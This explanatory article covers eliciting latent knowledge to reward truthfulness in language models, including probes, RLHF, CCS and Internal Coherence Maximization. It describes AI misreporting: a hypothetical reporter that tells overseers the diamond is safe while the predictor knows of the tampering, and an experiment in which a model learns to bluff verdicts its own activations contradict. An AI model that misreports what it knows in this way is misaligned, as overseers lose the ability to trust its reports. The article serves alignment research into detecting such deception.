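# Eliciting latent knowledge as a source of truthfulness rewards for language models

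## Human preference training and the problem of latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report information it has, including information that its ordinary outputs omit or contradict. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation. Some researchers look for this information in the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text. They fit a small classifier that estimates from those numbers whether a statement is true. Some have also used the estimate as a reward in training, so that answers the classifier rates as true receive a higher reward. Such a reward would do part of the work now done largely by people, who compare a model's answers and pick the better one.

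### Activations, layers and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it computes a vector for every token, called an activation, which is a list of typically several thousand numbers. Each layer uses the previous layer's activations, and the model uses the last layer's activations to calculate the probability of every possible next token. The numbers take whatever form helped prediction during training, without anyone assigning them a meaning in advance.

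A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property of the text from an activation. For simplicity, suppose an activation has two numbers instead of thousands. A model's activation is (2, −1) at the last token of "Paris is the capital of France" and (−1, 1) at the last token of "Paris is the capital of Italy". A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and adds a constant. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.5, the first sentence scores 2.0 and the second −1.5. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, converts these scores into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.18 that the sentence is true.

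In the simplest case, a researcher fits the probe's weights by collecting statements known to be true or false, recording the language model's activations on them, and adjusting the weights until the probe's probabilities match the known answers. Other methods, such as CCS, fit the weights without labels. Neither approach changes the language model itself.

Researchers often compare probes by their AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly drawn true statement above a randomly drawn false one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They can also use AUROC to choose a layer. Researchers at EleutherAI used the earliest layer where the AUROC's margin over 0.5 reached 95% of its maximum. If the best layer reached 0.90, they would use the first layer to reach 0.88. A high AUROC means that the activations carry information that distinguishes true statements from false ones, but it doesn't establish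 whether the model uses that information to choose its words.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of text. People wrote most of that text, so a model that predicts it well will also reproduce their misconceptions. The EleutherAI researchers note that models often do this even where their other abilities suggest that they have better information. The second stage trains the model on judgements of its answers, classically through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

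RLHF starts from preference labels. An evaluator sees a prompt x and two responses to it, and marks one as better. Developers then train a reward model, usually a language model refitted to output a single number r(x, y) for a response y, by minimising this loss over the labelled pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The term σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) is the probability that the reward model assigns to the evaluator's actual choice. If the chosen response gets a reward of 1.2 and the rejected one gets 0.2, the difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Swapping the two rewards lowers the probability to 0.27 and raises the loss to 1.31, so the pairs that the reward model ranks incorrectly have the most influence on fitting.

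The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards for the two answers being compared. Adding 10 to every reward would leave the loss unchanged, so no point on the reward scale stands for "acceptable" or "true". The preference label shows which answer was preferred, but not whether both were true or both were false.

The language model in training, now called the policy, then writes responses to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Pushed far enough, this drives the policy towards text that the reward model overrates, because the reward model is dependable only on text similar to what evaluators compared. Developers therefore deduct a KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. On average over its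 own responses, the policy maximises:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives to response y, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a reference model (usually the policy's starting state), and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model.

The policy that exactly maximizes this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Suppose evaluators cannot tell which of two answers is correct and slightly prefer the false one because it sounds more confident, so its reward is 0.5 higher. If β is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the false answer against the correct one by e^5, or roughly 150. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but it moves the policy in the same direction, so a small, consistent bias among evaluators can become a strong tendency in the policy.

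Truth affects these formulas only through the evaluators, who can mark down a false answer if they recognise it. The EleutherAI researchers warn that when evaluators can't tell an answer is false, a model may learn to produce "nice-sounding just-so stories" that people take for the truth. Such cases may become more common as models take on questions that few people can check.

### Truthfulness and honesty

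Truthfulness is saying what is true, while honesty is saying what one's own information indicates is true. The two usually go together, but not always. Suppose nearly every text in a model's training data gives 1847 as the birth year of a minor composer, but the parish register correctly gives 1849. If a user asks for the year and the model answers 1847, the answer is honest because it matches the model's information, but untruthful because it is wrong. If another user says she is fairly sure it was 1849 and the model agrees, although its activations still favour 1847, the answer is truthful but dishonest.

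A probe can at best recover the information a model has, so rewarding the model for agreeing with a good probe rewards honesty. This makes the model truthful only to the extent that its information is correct. An evaluator with a reliable answer key can reward truthfulness directly, but without one, the evaluator rewards answers that match their own beliefs.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues based their account on an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators. Its core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and a search procedure picks the actions with the best predicted judgement. This setup is close to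 RLHF, with predicted video in place of written answers.

Some plans would score well only because the camera footage looks fine. A sequence of actions too complicated for anyone to follow might end with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or with a doctored camera that keeps showing the real one. The argument is that the predictor could hardly have forecast that footage unless its computation represented the tampering somewhere, and this representation is the latent knowledge. In a simpler example from Christiano's talk *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a video model may infer the positions and velocities of objects, although nobody asked for them, because they help it predict the next frame.

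Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible, but they do not want to depend on it. The approach might fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan, and they consider it dangerous in itself to keep adding sensors to guard against the system that is supposed to protect the diamond.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes questioning the predictor through a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People label training scenes that are simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. These can include tampering attempts clumsy enough for anyone to spot. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly in scenes that people cannot judge.

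Two very different reporters would perform equally well in this training. The direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's own representation of the scene and converts it into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they lie inside the vault or inside a robber's pack. *ARC's first technical report* identifies the core difficulty as learning this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The human simulator avoids the mapping by taking from the predictor only what a person would see (the footage and the list of actions) and working out what a person would conclude from it.

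In any scene that people label correctly, the human conclusion matches the truth, so both reporters give the same answer. The training loss depends only on the answers, so it is also the same for both. Collecting more scenes does not help, because a scene gets into the training set only if people can judge it. In the scene with hidden tampering, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that all is well. Nobody can add that scene to the training set with the right label, because the tampering fools the labellers.

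Labelling mistakes further favour the simulator over the translator. Suppose people label 10,000 scenes and predictably get 100 wrong, for instance by overlooking a certain kind of glare on the lens. A perfect translator's answers will differ from those 100 labels, but a perfect simulator will reproduce the mistakes and so have a lower loss.

The same argument applies to chatbots. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* argues that when a language model learns from a questioner's verdicts, and the questioner makes no mistakes, training does not favour telling the truth over saying what the questioner already thinks.

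This argument shows only that the labels do not determine which reporter training will produce. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible, at first sight, that training would produce the translator, because the predictor already has a model of the scene and translating from it may be the most natural way to answer. But their research method is deliberately strict. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, a "breaker" describes a possible world in which it fails, and after one coherent failure the builder must try again. In the vault example, the breaker assumes that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by conditional probabilities. Real models are less tidy, but the justification for this assumption is that a sound strategy should work in the tidy case too, and that messier reasoning would probably make an honest reporter harder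 to train.

Someone who only needs a method that works on existing models can treat it as an empirical question whether those models store truth in a form that is simpler to read out than a prediction of what people would say. Linear probes are attractive because a weighted sum of activations is far too simple to simulate a person's reasoning by itself. A probe could still pick up a simulation that the model has already computed, though, and pretraining on human writing favours models that compute what people believe.

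### How often current models guess

No one has built the SmartVault, but there is an everyday relative of the problem in current chatbots, which often state an answer when they do not have one. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

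incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model failed to get right. The current version of the test dates from October 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public. Scores on the old and new versions mostly agree.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported November hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their maximum effort setting. About three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the two lowest rates of any model on the test, at 11% and 4%. Models that know more have not reliably guessed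 less. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second of all models for accuracy but guessed more than its predecessor, and Carbon answered more questions correctly than Argon but had nearly three times its hallucination rate.

The rate leaves out how many questions a model got right in the first place. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, in effect correct minus incorrect answers per 100 questions, and from the two figures one can work out roughly what a user would meet:

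| Model (effort setting) | Hallucination rate | Correct per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Partial or declined per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 5.5 gives the most correct answers of the three and also by far the most false ones.

Ordinary scoring encourages guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns none, so a model does best by attempting every question. If a wrong answer loses a point, as in the net score, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds one half. Evaluators who prefer a confident reply to an admission of ignorance create much the same incentive through their preference labels.

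All of these figures come from outputs, and a wrong output can have two causes. The model may have guessed without any basis, or it may have honestly repeated an error it learned from its training data. The test counts both as hallucinations. Telling them apart would require checking whether the model's activations differ between a guess and a firmly held mistake. For the leading commercial models, only the companies that run them can do this.

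## Why probe scores might scale better than human labels

The argument for taking rewards from a model's activations instead of from evaluators' judgements depends on five claims:

1. Evaluators reward the answers they believe.
2. When evaluators share a mistake, more labels do not remove it.
3. On some questions, a model has better information than its evaluators.
4. Researchers can read that information out of the model with few labels or none.
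5. Reading it is cheap enough to do for every response in training.

If all five claims are true, the advantage of probe scores over human labels should grow as models improve, because people's ability to judge answers stays roughly the same while each new model contains more knowledge for a probe to read. The claims about evaluators are hard to dispute, but the evidence for the claims about models is much more mixed.

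### Mistakes that evaluators share

Without an answer key, evaluators can reward only what they believe. In a December 2022 post on how Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) might help keep very capable models honest, its co-inventor Collin Burns describes two bad outcomes once a model can make claims that people cannot assess. Developers can restrict the model to claims that evaluators can check, which wastes much of its ability, or they can let it go further and reward some false claims.

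The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to collect several and take the majority. Suppose a question touches on a common misconception, so that each labeller picks the false answer with probability 0.7. They share the pull towards the false answer, but each decides independently. The majority of 11 labellers is wrong if at least six of them pick the false answer:

P(majority wrong) = Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) · 0.7^k · 0.3^(11−k) ≈ 0.92

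If each labeller independently has a 70% chance of being wrong, a majority vote of three is wrong 78% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is wrong more than 99.99% of the time. If the chance is 30%, a majority vote of 11 is wrong only 8% of the time, which is why voting works so well against slips of attention. Adding labellers therefore helps only when each one is wrong less than half the time. Better labellers, more time or better reference works can bring the error rate below half, but only while somebody is able to find the answer.

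A reward model learns from the share of labellers who prefer each answer, so more labels don't help if most labellers prefer the false one. If 70% choose it, the average preference loss is lowest when σ(r_false − r_true) = 0.7, which makes the false answer's reward higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Ten times as many labels would estimate this gap more precisely but not shrink it. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the false answer over the true one by e^8.47, or about 4,800.

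### Answers that a checker can grade

It doesn't matter whether probe scores scale better than human labels when developers already have the right answers. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models on factual questions with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting ignorance and −1 for a wrong answer. Another language model, rather than a probe, judged whether each response was correct.

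The middle value matters because GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group has two responses, one admitting ignorance and one wrong, and both get −1, neither is above average and the policy learns nothing from them. With the three-valued reward, the admission scores higher and becomes more probable.

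Wei and colleagues compared this with a two-valued reward and with an RLHF baseline. On CRAG, a question-answering benchmark on which the model could consult retrieved documents, Llama 3.1 8B gave these results:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| +1 if correct, otherwise −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
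| +1, 0 or −1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-valued reward cut wrong answers by more than half and raised the number of correct ones, but it depended on a good judge. When the researchers replaced the language model judge with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model declined about 96% of the questions and got essentially none right.

Answer keys exist for trivia, school mathematics and much of programming, but not for a medical opinion on an unusual case or for most of the questions that people would like future models to settle. A probe could be worth using in those cases.

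### What activations hold and outputs omit

It is difficult to test directly whether a model has better information than any evaluator, because someone has to know the answers to grade the test. Most experiments have tested the weaker claim that a model's activations contain correct answers that its outputs omit.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested linear probes on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two small models of that period. It compared the answer each model rated more probable with the output of a probe trained on labelled answers. The probes were more accurate on all three datasets. For GPT-J, the probe's accuracy was 62.5% against the model's 61.8% on general yes-or-no questions, 88.6% against 84.1% on science exam questions, and 71.0% against 50.4% on a set of true and false factual statements.

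Some earlier researchers had described such gaps as a kind of lying. Liu and colleagues checked how confident the probe and the output each were when they disagreed. If a model were concealing an answer, the probe should be confidently right where the output is confidently wrong. They found a significant number of such cases only among the factual statements, where the probe also made many errors. More often, one of the two was unsure, or each did better on a different part of the data. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that answers they rated 70% likely were right about 70% of the time.

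The comparison also favoured the probes because they were trained on labelled answers, while the models had only a prompt. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labelled answers too, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 points on factual statements, but trailed it by 1.7 points on the yes-or-no questions. Training the probes on the task may therefore explain a good part of what looked like hidden knowledge.

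Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed a stricter test, with a definition of knowledge that applies equally to outputs and activations. Take a question, collect correct and incorrect answers to it, and let some scoring method S rate each one. The model's knowledge of the question, relative to S, is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

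K = (number of pairs with S(correct) > S(incorrect)) / (number of pairs)

With two correct and three incorrect answers, there are six pairs, and a method that orders five of them correctly gets K = 0.83. A model has hidden knowledge if some method that reads its activations gets a clearly higher average K than every method that uses only its output probabilities. One of the output-based methods was to ask the model whether a proposed answer was true and record the probability of "True".

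The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book or which company made a given product. A linear probe on the activations did better than every output method in all three models they tested. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Meta's Llama 3 8B to 57% for Google's Gemma 2 9B. The researchers trained the probe on about 2,000 labelled questions about other facts, so it could have learned what a correct answer looks like in the activations, but not the answers themselves. This removes much of the doubt about the 2023 result.

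On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the policy produces, so even a perfect probe would have no correct response to reward on those questions.

### A model that learns to bluff

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, November 2026) provides a cleaner case, because the researchers could watch a model stop reporting something it had previously reported. They studied rewards based on a checker that can confirm only one of two verdicts. For example, a model might have to say whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the function fails, a program can confirm this, but no finite set of tests can confirm the answer "correct".

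Suppose a model receives a reward of b for answering "correct", r for answering "buggy" with a working counterexample, and zero otherwise. On a buggy program, bluffing with "correct" always earns b. An honest attempt earns pr on average, where p is the probability that the counterexample works. Bluffing therefore earns more whenever b > pr. For one of the code models, p was 0.735 and b was 0.3, so r had to be above 0.41 for an honest attempt to earn more on average than bluffing.

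This comparison predicted the results well. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model bluffing almost everywhere. Runs below 1 usually did, though some just below it recovered because training improved the model's honest attempts fast enough. Early in training the requirement is stricter. Correct programs teach the model to answer "correct", and the habit spreads to buggy ones. To a first approximation, a training step increases honesty only if

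p̃ · r/b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards the programs on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ measures the influence of the correct programs, which weakens as the model settles on a verdict for them. Too large a reward also does harm. When pr/b was 3, both code models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy.

Bottman and Oblomkov used logic puzzles to study what happened inside a 3-billion-parameter model. The model had to say whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules, and bluffing meant saying that it did. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a linear probe to the activations at the puzzle's last token, and it classified 99% of cases correctly. They then left the probe unchanged. In ten runs on this task, the model came to bluff, giving the honest verdict on at most 1% of the puzzles where the conclusion did not follow.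 Yet the old probe still separated these puzzles from those where the conclusion followed, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99.

However, the scores had shifted, and only their ordering remained intact. At its original cutoff, the probe misclassified between 55% and 98% of the puzzles with no valid derivation, in agreement with the model's new answers. A reward based on whether the model's answer matched the probe's classification at that cutoff would have rewarded most of the bluffs. Reading the activations of a frozen copy of the starting model would avoid this particular drift.

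The experiment shows that a model can stop reporting information it still has. But the experiment used a small model on an artificial task, and the probe was trained on labels, which were easy to get because the program that generated the puzzles also supplied the answers. The case for scaling depends on finding a direction like the probe's when nobody knows the answers.

That is hard because the activations contain other answer-like information besides the truth. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two sets of linear probes on the same models, one trained to predict the right option and one to predict the option the model would choose. The first set was more accurate than the models themselves on every benchmark. The second predicted the models' choices even more accurately, often above 90%. The training labels determined which of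 the two each probe learned to predict.

### How many features behave like truth

Burns argued in his 2022 post that making this choice should require very little outside information. A language model benefits from tracking whether a text is true, because a passage full of true statements will probably continue with more of them. Useful features often correspond to simple directions in activation space, as sentiment appears to. Truth is also logically consistent, in that if a statement is true, its negation is false. Few other features of a text have that property, so a search for features that do should find only a few. CCS does this kind of search by looking for consistent answers to a statement and its negation.

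Burns expected the list of candidate features to contain what the model itself takes to be true, what a human would say, and perhaps one or two more. A model is unlikely to represent what Bill Gates would think of every statement unless the prompt is about him. Picking one feature from n candidates takes log₂(n) bits. Burns guessed that one to three bits would remain (two to eight candidates), and thought that even ten bits (1,024 candidates) would not be very different. Either amount is far less information than it takes to fit thousands of probe weights to labelled data.

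However, "what a human would say" may pass every test that truth passes, since a person who accepts a statement will normally reject its negation. This is another form of the human simulator in the SmartVault example. Burns raised this problem and suspected that the models of 2022 might represent nothing beyond what a human would say. In that case, CCS could work well on questions that people can answer and provide no information about the others.

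He suggested a way to tell the two features apart, which he credits to Beth Barnes. On questions that only a superhuman model could answer, the "what a human would say" feature should stay around 50%, because a human would not know, while the model's own estimate should be confident. The confident direction is the one to use. This works only on questions where people would be undecided. Where people share a misconception, both features would be confident but give opposite answers, and nothing would show which was right.

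Burns also raised a less discussed worry, that a very capable model might have the relevant information without connecting it to sentences. For example, MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, has superhuman concepts of board positions but no words for them. Burns thought that suitable prompts or changes in training could deal with this problem, but his experiments did not address it.

The short list is also an assumption about what activations contain, and may be too optimistic. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that methods that don't use labels tend to pick out whatever feature is most prominent in a dataset, such as political leaning.

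### Internal Coherence Maximization

The strongest evidence that training can do without human labels comes from Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that uses no probe. Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduced it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). Given a set of unlabelled claims, ICM searches for the true/false labels that make the most sense together, according to a pretrained model.

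ICM measures this in two ways. Mutual predictability is how well the model can predict each label when its prompt contains all the other labelled claims:

P(D) = Σ log P(label i | claim i, all other labelled claims)

Labels that follow a single concept familiar to the model will predict one another and score well. Giving every claim the same label would score well too, so ICM also counts contradictions I(D), such as two different answers to one sum that are both marked true. The total score is

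U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where α starts at 50. The search then runs as follows:

1. Put random labels on a few claims (typically eight) and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, preferably one with a logical connection to those already labelled. Claims that have a label can come up again, which allows the search to correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more probable in light of all the others.
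4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the two claims involved and keep the one with the highest U.
5. Keep the new labels if U has risen. If it has changed by a negative amount Δ, keep them anyway with probability e^(Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls from 10 towards 0.01 as the search goes on.
6. Return to step 2. When the claims have labels, fine-tune the model on them or place them in its prompt as examples.

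Accepting some bad changes early helps the search recover from a poor start. With the published settings, a change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2% chance at step 1,000. Step 4 is necessary because α is so large. If the model's probability for each of four labels rises from 0.5 to 0.9, U rises by about 118, so one or two contradictions would barely affect the total.

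ICM can distinguish a set of labels from the same set with every "true" and "false" swapped, which methods that check only for consistency cannot do. Wen and colleagues give the example of four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two comparisons for hacking unit tests and writing correct code. Swapping the labels creates no contradiction, but the model has learned from ordinary text what "true" and "false" mean, so it assigns one version a much higher probability.

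The researchers tested ICM with Llama models on four tasks: grading solutions to school math problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca), and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table shows accuracy on new examples. Reference labels are the benchmark's own correct answers.

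| Task | Trained on reference labels | Trained on crowdsourced labels | Trained on ICM labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | – | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Blog author's gender | 80.5% | – | 79.7% | – |

Wen and colleagues write that they were very sceptical at first, because their results looked too close to those from training on the real labels. They repeated the work with the labels deleted from the files, and one of them replicated it independently on another model. ICM's labels also worked better than equally accurate labels made by adding random errors to the correct ones, probably because ICM's mistakes fit the model's understanding of the task.

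The four results are not equally relevant to the scaling argument. On Alpaca, the test answers are majority votes of four people, while each crowdsourced training label came from one person. Beating those labels shows that ICM removes individual noise, which a larger panel would also do, but it can't show that ICM corrects a mistake the panel shares, because the test would count that mistake as correct. TruthfulQA is more relevant, because many people hold the misconceptions in it. But the people who wrote the benchmark knew the right answers, and presumably so did many of the people who wrote the model's training text.

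Predicting a blogger's gender from their posts comes closest to a task on which models have better information than their evaluators. Five hired annotators reached about 60% accuracy, while the model trained on ICM's labels reached nearly 80%. The correct answers were known only because the bloggers had reported their own gender. The researchers chose the task to measure what a pretrained model can already do.

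ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. To show this, the researchers made up an arbitrary rule that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance at picking the better poem. The same limit applies to any standard of truth or good conduct that differs from the one most prominent in the model.

### An assistant trained without preference labels

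Wen and colleagues then used ICM to produce the preference labels for RLHF. They took 5,000 pairs of responses and had the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet label which response in each pair was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". Long examples would not fit into one prompt, so they used a variant of ICM that splits the data into groups, fine-tunes the model on all but one group and relabels the group left out. They trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, using a reward model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

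The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were of higher quality on tasks with definite answers. A checker can often supply the reward on those tasks, so the weakness may matter less in practice. A larger reservation is that another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, graded both assistants. It is impressive that ICM can produce an assistant that a production reward model scores equally well, but those scores don't measure truthfulness.

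Tests of the reward models themselves showed the opposite of what we would expect if probe-like methods gain on human labels as models improve. With 5,000 examples each, ICM labels slightly outperformed human labels for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weaker model, but human labels did better on average for Claude 4 Sonnet. On two especially hard test sets, most reward models were close to guessing, while the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 66%. Two models are far too few to establish a trend, and Wen and colleagues still predict that ICM will do better once models are broadly superhuman at the tasks in question.

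People also had to write the description of what makes a response better and decide which labels count as contradictory. They would still have to check that the model interprets the description as intended.

A preliminary experiment from January 2026 hints that coherence can help expose deception in claims that a judge does not understand. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters assessed honest and deliberately deceptive solutions written by GPT-5, a vastly more capable model. The small model was fooled when asked for a direct verdict. The researchers then took the log-probability it gave to a set of solutions on the same topic and subtracted the sum of the solutions' separate log-probabilities. If two solutions score −10 and −12 separately and −19 together, the difference is 3, which means that each solution makes the other more likely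 under the model. Honest solutions got higher values than deceptive ones. Deceptive solutions written to be more consistent with one another might close this gap.

### The price of a reading

A linear probe adds almost no compute to running a model. In Llama 3.1 8B, an activation has 4,096 numbers, so a score takes 4,096 multiplications, while the model performs roughly 8 billion for every token. If the activations come from a separate scorer model, that model must first process the response, which takes far more compute than the probe. A conventional reward model must process the response too, so compared with RLHF, probes save mostly on labels and reward model training, and only a little on scoring.

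ICM takes more compute to set up. On the three main benchmarks, it needed two to four search steps per label, each with a prompt full of other examples (160 for Alpaca). Canavan and colleagues used a simpler procedure that labels all the examples, puts those labels into the prompts for the next round, and repeats. They report similar label accuracy with much less compute.

An unsupervised probe is cheaper than both of these but much less accurate. CCS trailed ICM by 10 points on GSM8K, 15 on Alpaca and 28 on TruthfulQA, even though Wen and colleagues favoured CCS by reporting its best result over all layers and both ways of deciding which end of the probe's scale meant "true". On Alpaca, the task closest to preference labelling, CCS scored 53%, barely better than chance.

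## Contrast pairs and the CCS method

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS, which searches for a direction in a model's activations along which the "yes" and "no" answers to a question get opposite ratings.

### From a question to two activations

To make a contrast pair, a researcher writes out a question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher doesn't need to know which answer is correct. Other mutually exclusive answers also work, such as "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment of a film review.

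The language model reads each text separately, and the researcher records the activation at the last token, by which point the model has processed both the question and the proposed answer. Each question yields one "yes" activation and one "no" activation.

The two activations in a pair differ for at least two reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one text is true and the other false. Only the second difference is useful, but the first is often larger. Suppose again that an activation has just two numbers, and that the first depends on the final word and the second on truth:

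| Text | Activation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is Paris in Italy? Yes | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is Paris in Italy? No | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

A probe that used only the first number could give every "yes" text a probability of 0.993 and every "no" text 0.007. Its ratings would be perfectly consistent but contain no information about cats or Paris. To prevent this, CCS subtracts the average "yes" activation from each "yes" activation and the average "no" activation from each "no" activation. In the example, the averages are (5, 0) and (−5, 0), so the subtraction removes the effect of the final word and leaves the truth value. Burns and colleagues also rescaled the activations, which they considered less important.

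This step works properly only if "yes" is the right answer about half the time. If "yes" were right for every question, the average "yes" activation would be (5, 1) and the average "no" activation (−5, −1), and subtracting them would remove the truth value too. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* tested less extreme imbalances. Performance dropped considerably once one answer was right for 80% of the questions on IMDB film reviews, and for about 90% on RTE, a set of questions about whether one sentence implies another.

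Burns and colleagues balanced all their datasets, which requires knowing the answers. Balance is unlikely for some questions, such as the replication's example of whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic for humanity, where the answer should nearly always be "no". Even with balanced data, the most prominent difference left after normalisation may not be truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that CCS implicitly assumes it is.

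### The loss and the score

CCS applies a linear probe to the normalised activations. Call the resulting probability of truth p⁺ for the "yes" text and p⁻ for the "no" text. The loss for one question is

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is zero when the probe gives at least one of the two texts a probability of 0. After fitting, the score for "yes" is

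score = 0.5 · (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

Some examples show how these behave:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total loss | Score for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

A probe could reach zero consistency loss by assigning every text a probability of 0.5, or zero confidence loss by calling every text false. Neither probe would distinguish true from false, and the sum of the two losses penalises both.

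The score averages two estimates of the probability that "yes" is right. The probe gives the "yes" text a 0.9 chance of being true. It gives the "no" text a 0.2 chance, which implies 0.8 for "yes", so the score is 0.85. Averaging also cancels any error that affects both texts equally. If the probe rated both texts 0.1 too high, at 1.0 and 0.3, the score would still be 0.85. EleutherAI found that comparing the two texts this way was often necessary for good performance.

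CCS fits the probe by gradient descent, starting from random weights and repeatedly adjusting them to lower the average loss over all the pairs. Burns and colleagues did this ten times from different starting points and kept the probe with the lowest loss, so they needed no labels to choose between runs either.

A probe can answer correctly even when its probabilities for "yes" and "no" are inconsistent. If it gives 0.95 to "yes" and 0.7 to "no", for example, its score is 0.625, so it answers "yes", but its loss is 0.91. The 2023 re-examination *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* found that, on new questions, probes often rated both answers true or both false, usually giving the right one the higher probability. Their loss on these questions was sometimes above 0.20, the loss a probe would get by assigning 0.4 to every answer, but their accuracy remained high.

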